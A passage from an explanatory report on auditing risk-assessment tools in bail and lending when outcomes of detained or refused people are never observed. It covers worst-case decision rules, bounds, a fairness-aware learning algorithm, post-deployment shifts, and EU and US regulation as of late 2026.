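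The max-min rule also covers only decisions that treat everyone with the same recorded features alike. The court could instead leave high-risk cases to its judges, which is not one of the tool's two options. Compared with the judges' decisions, detaining the whole stratum would save 4,400 units by preventing the 80 recorded failures, but lose 5,400 by detaining the 120 people who were released and came to court. The judges therefore do better than full detention by 1,000 units, whatever the other 200 defendants would have done.

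The court could also use a lottery to release 45% of the high-risk stratum. The loss would then be 9,900 units whatever the failure rate, compared with a worst case of 12,600 for detaining everyone. Rambachan and colleagues allow lotteries when they define the best rule, but their formula for worst-case welfare is correct only for all-or-nothing decisions. The objection to a lottery is that it would jail some people and free others with identical records.

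The court has only estimates of the bounds. Rambachan and colleagues define regret as the worst-case welfare a court loses by using estimated bounds instead of the true ones, and prove that it shrinks to zero as the estimates improve. An estimation error changes a decision only if the estimated weighted average and the true one fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then the distance from the true average to the threshold, which cannot exceed the error. If the estimates are wrong by two percentage points on average, regret is at most 0.02 on the scale where the payoffs add up to 1.

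The printed theorem gives a looser guarantee because it limits the squared regret using root-mean-square errors, whereas the paper's description refers to mean squared errors. With errors of two points in each bound, the theorem would allow a regret of 0.28.

This guarantee compares the court's decisions only with those of a perfectly calculated max-min rule. If the true failure rate in the high-risk stratum were 35%, releasing everyone would produce a loss of 7,700 units and detaining everyone a loss of 11,700, yet detention would still have zero regret in the paper's sense. The guarantee also depends on the ratio limits being correct.

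### How planning for the worst case can keep people out

A lender neither earns nor loses money when it refuses an application, so the max-min rule compares only the upper bound with the threshold. Suppose a bank earns $400 from a repaid loan and loses $9,600 on a default. Its threshold is the break-even default rate, 4%. The bank would fund the first of the two hypothetical kinds of applicant in Section 8, whose upper bound was 3.3%, and refuse the second, whose upper bound was 4.5%. The second bound was that high largely because the bank had rarely funded such applicants.

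Once the bank refuses all these applicants, it gets no new outcomes that could lower the bound. If it had funded 60% of them instead of 20%, and the funded default rate had stayed at 2.5%, the upper bound would be 3.5% and they would qualify. Past refusals can therefore justify further refusals, even for people who would repay.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* argues that a decision maker must sometimes accept uncertain applicants to avoid settling on a poor policy. It proposes SELLF, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, approving each simulated applicant with a probability that depends on their recorded features. SELLF trains a second model on the outcomes of approved applicants to predict the outcomes of refused ones. It incurs one penalty when the estimated gap between groups is too large, and another that grows as refused applicants become less like those approved so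 far, because the predictions are then less reliable. It can reduce the second penalty by approving more of the uncertain applicants.

The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations that start from real data but follow simple invented rules. In the lending simulation, each person has a credit score from 1 to 10. Repaying a loan raises it by one point, defaulting lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The lender gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default. The fairness measure is the gap between groups' approval rates among people who would repay.

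The table compares SELLF with PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises reward alone, and with two versions of a fairness algorithm called POCAR. One version measures the gap among accepted people only, and the other has access to every outcome. Each algorithm started with 1,000 units, and the aim was a gap below 0.05.

| Algorithm | Lending: gap, reward | Bail: gap, reward | School admission: gap, reward |
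|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38, 1,625 | 0.09, 999 | 0.15, 1,220 |
| POCAR, accepted people only | 0.37, 1,627 | 0.06, 839 | 0.14, 1,203 |
| POCAR, all outcomes | 0.05, 1,157 | 0.08, 920 | 0.12, 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03, 1,246 | 0.05, 991 | 0.12, 1,132 |

In lending, the ordinary version of POCAR did little better than PPO because it measured the gap in approval rates only among accepted applicants, where the rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero. SELLF removed most of the true gap, but its gain over the starting 1,000 units was about 60% smaller than PPO's. It earned more and approved more people than the version of POCAR with access to all outcomes.

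The bail simulation adds 0.1 units for each release of someone who does not reoffend and subtracts 0.9 for each release of someone who does. No algorithm finished above the 1,000 units it started with. FOCOPS finished with exactly 1,000 in every run, the same result as jailing everyone. In the school simulation, no algorithm reached the target gap.

Accepting more uncertain people did not always help. A separate lending test measured the gap in the share of correct decisions. In that test, the largest weight on SELLF's second penalty led to too many approvals and the largest true gap of any weight tested.

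These experiments assume selection on observables. The assumption is reasonable when an algorithm makes every decision from recorded features and chance, but it fails if judges can override the algorithm or applicants can decline a loan. The paper also acknowledges that learning from live decisions may be infeasible when the consequences are serious, as they are in bail. A bank could more easily approve some loans at random, as Section 7 described.

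### What the recorded outcome measures

A correct ratio limit gives valid bounds for the outcome in the records, which may not be the outcome the deployer cares about. The study of Commonwealth Bank's personal loans counts only defaults within five months, so a borrower who stops paying in the eighth month counts as a success. Suppose 2% of one group of borrowers default within five months and 5% default over the life of the loan, while the figures for another group are 3% and 4%. A score based on five-month defaults would rank the first group as safer, even though it defaults more often over the whole loan.

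Rearrest has a similar weakness because it depends on policing as well as behaviour. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are 10% and 5%, so a tool that predicts rearrest would rate the first group as twice as risky. Raising the ratio limit would not correct this, because the limit compares rearrest between released and detained defendants. Evidence about unreported offences might correct it.

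Liu and colleagues recommend that an organisation set out how its resources and decisions connect to short-term outcomes it can measure and to its longer-term goals. For a court, attendance is a short-term outcome and public safety is a longer-term goal. The organisation can then at least identify which of these links its records cover.

### What detention or refusal causes

The true outcome, Y*, is what would happen if a defendant were released or a loan were funded. The bounds therefore don't cover how being detained or refused a loan affects people. A deployer has to account for those effects separately, and they can change the decision.

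Suppose the court in the example learns that people often lose their jobs because of detention, and values this harm at 20 units per detained defendant, whether or not that person would have come to court. For someone whose chance of failing is p, the expected loss from detention is now 45(1 − p) + 20, while the expected loss from release is still 55p. The two are equal at p = 65%. The bounds for the high-risk stratum are still 30% to 60%. They did not settle the decision before, but they now lie entirely below the threshold, so the court should release the whole stratum.

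Liu and colleagues argue that an organisation should evaluate a tool as a change in policy as well as a predictor. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. But an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect. Accurate predictions do not guarantee better results, because results also depend on how staff use them and what help is available.

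The relevant comparison is between the tool and what the organisation would otherwise do, such as rely on judges' discretion. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced risk assessments in 2017. They also warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider criminal justice reforms. A deployer cannot use bounds on a tool's error rates to separate these effects either.

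### Changes after deployment

The bounds describe the people and decisions in past records. Liu and colleagues point out that many organisations buy tools developed for a different population or setting. One example is a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When tested outside its original setting, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

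A deployer can adjust the bounds for a change in the mix of defendants. If 600 of next year's 1,000 defendants are high-risk instead of 400, and failure rates within each stratum stay the same, the lower bound on the overall failure rate rises from 17.5% to 21.7% and the upper bound from 31.0% to 40.7%. The court can make this correction because it records every defendant's stratum. It cannot correct in the same way for a change in the failure rates within strata, such as one caused by new text-message reminders.

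The outcome ratio depends on whom judges release, so it can change even if the defendants stay the same. In the Section 5 example, where judges have private information, the ratio was higher when they released fewer people. Evidence about the ratio from before a tool is in use may therefore not apply to records collected afterwards.

Staff may also ignore the tool. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers mostly ignored recommendations about which employment programmes would help jobseekers most. Error rates calculated as if staff always followed the tool would not describe the decisions people received in such a pilot.

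### Which fairness criterion to use

In Section 5, under selection on observables, the tool had the same precision for both groups of defendants but a higher false positive rate for group B. The tool could count as fair if fairness requires a score to mean the same thing in each group, but not if it requires defendants who would come to court to face the same chance of detention in both groups.

Complete outcome data would not resolve this disagreement, because that comparison already treats the unseen outcomes as known. The bounds can show which gaps are certain and which depend on the ratio limit, but the choice between criteria depends on what the court owes defendants. An auditor who reports only the criterion with the narrowest interval makes that choice for a bad reason, because the width of an interval does not indicate how important the gap is.

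### Accuracy and discrimination rules as of December 2026

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among the high-risk uses of AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle. Providers must include the accuracy levels, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use.

These requirements do not yet apply to credit scoring. According to the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An amending law adopted in May 2026 postponed the deadlines, partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard for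 high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

Article 15 does not mention outcomes missing because of past decisions or specify whose outcomes a provider should use to measure accuracy. Article 10 comes closer by requiring providers to identify gaps in their data that could prevent compliance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* warns that an assessment under Article 15 may be wrong if it uses only observed outcomes. In the running example, a provider could accurately report a true positive rate of 61.5% among released defendants, although the rate among all defendants is at least 63.2% under ratio limits of 1/2 and 2.

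The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The regulation used to recognise disparate impact, which is liability for policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without a legitimate justification. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB published the rule on 22 April, with effect from 21 July. The Act still prohibits intentional discrimination.

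The CFPB notes that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders may still face them. The new rule is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it was the second such suit.

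The CFPB's explanation of disparate impact does not mention missing outcomes. A lender can calculate the first part of such a claim, a difference in approval rates, without those outcomes because it knows whom it approved. They matter when the lender defends its score as a good predictor of default, or when a plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory, equally accurate alternative. Data on funded loans alone cannot establish either point for all applicants. The frontier test in Section 5 can sometimes identify a better alternative without the missing outcomes, but only under restrictive conditions.

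### What an audit should report

An audit of a tool should report its target population, the share of that population whose outcomes nobody observed, the ratio limits and the evidence for them, the resulting interval, and the breakdown value of each main conclusion. The table gives these for the invented court and for Commonwealth Bank's credit score.

| Item | Invented court | Commonwealth Bank |
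|---|---|---|
| Target population | All defendants, released or detained | All personal loan applications, funded or not |
| Outcome | Failure to appear after release | Default within five months |
| Share unselected | 17% of the low-risk stratum, 50% of the high-risk stratum | About two-thirds |
| Ratio limits | 1 to 3 for low-risk defendants, 0.75 to 1.75 for high-risk ones | 1 to 1.5 |
| Justification | Random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges | No outside evidence |
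| Interval | Failure rates of 10.0% to 13.3% and 35% to 55% | AUC of 0.575 to 0.705 |
| Breakdown value | 4 for detaining the high-risk stratum at a 25% threshold | 1.69 for the difference in squared error between income groups |

The court's limits come from the evidence in Section 7, not from the values of 1/2 and 2 used to introduce the method. Limits of 1/2 and 2 would exclude some ratios that are consistent with the evidence for low-risk defendants and include some that are inconsistent with it for high-risk defendants. Rambachan and colleagues recommend basing such limits on knowledge of the field or on an empirical strategy, but they do neither in their illustration with the bank's data.

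The auditor should choose the limits before calculating the results and state whether they apply to failures or successes. The auditor should also state the lower limit used for each breakdown value. The court's value of 4 assumes a lower limit equal to the reciprocal of the upper one, while the bank's value of 1.69 uses a lower limit of 1.

If some people had no chance of selection, such as applicants below a hard credit-score cut-off, the auditor should report how many there are and which approach from Section 6 the audit uses for them.
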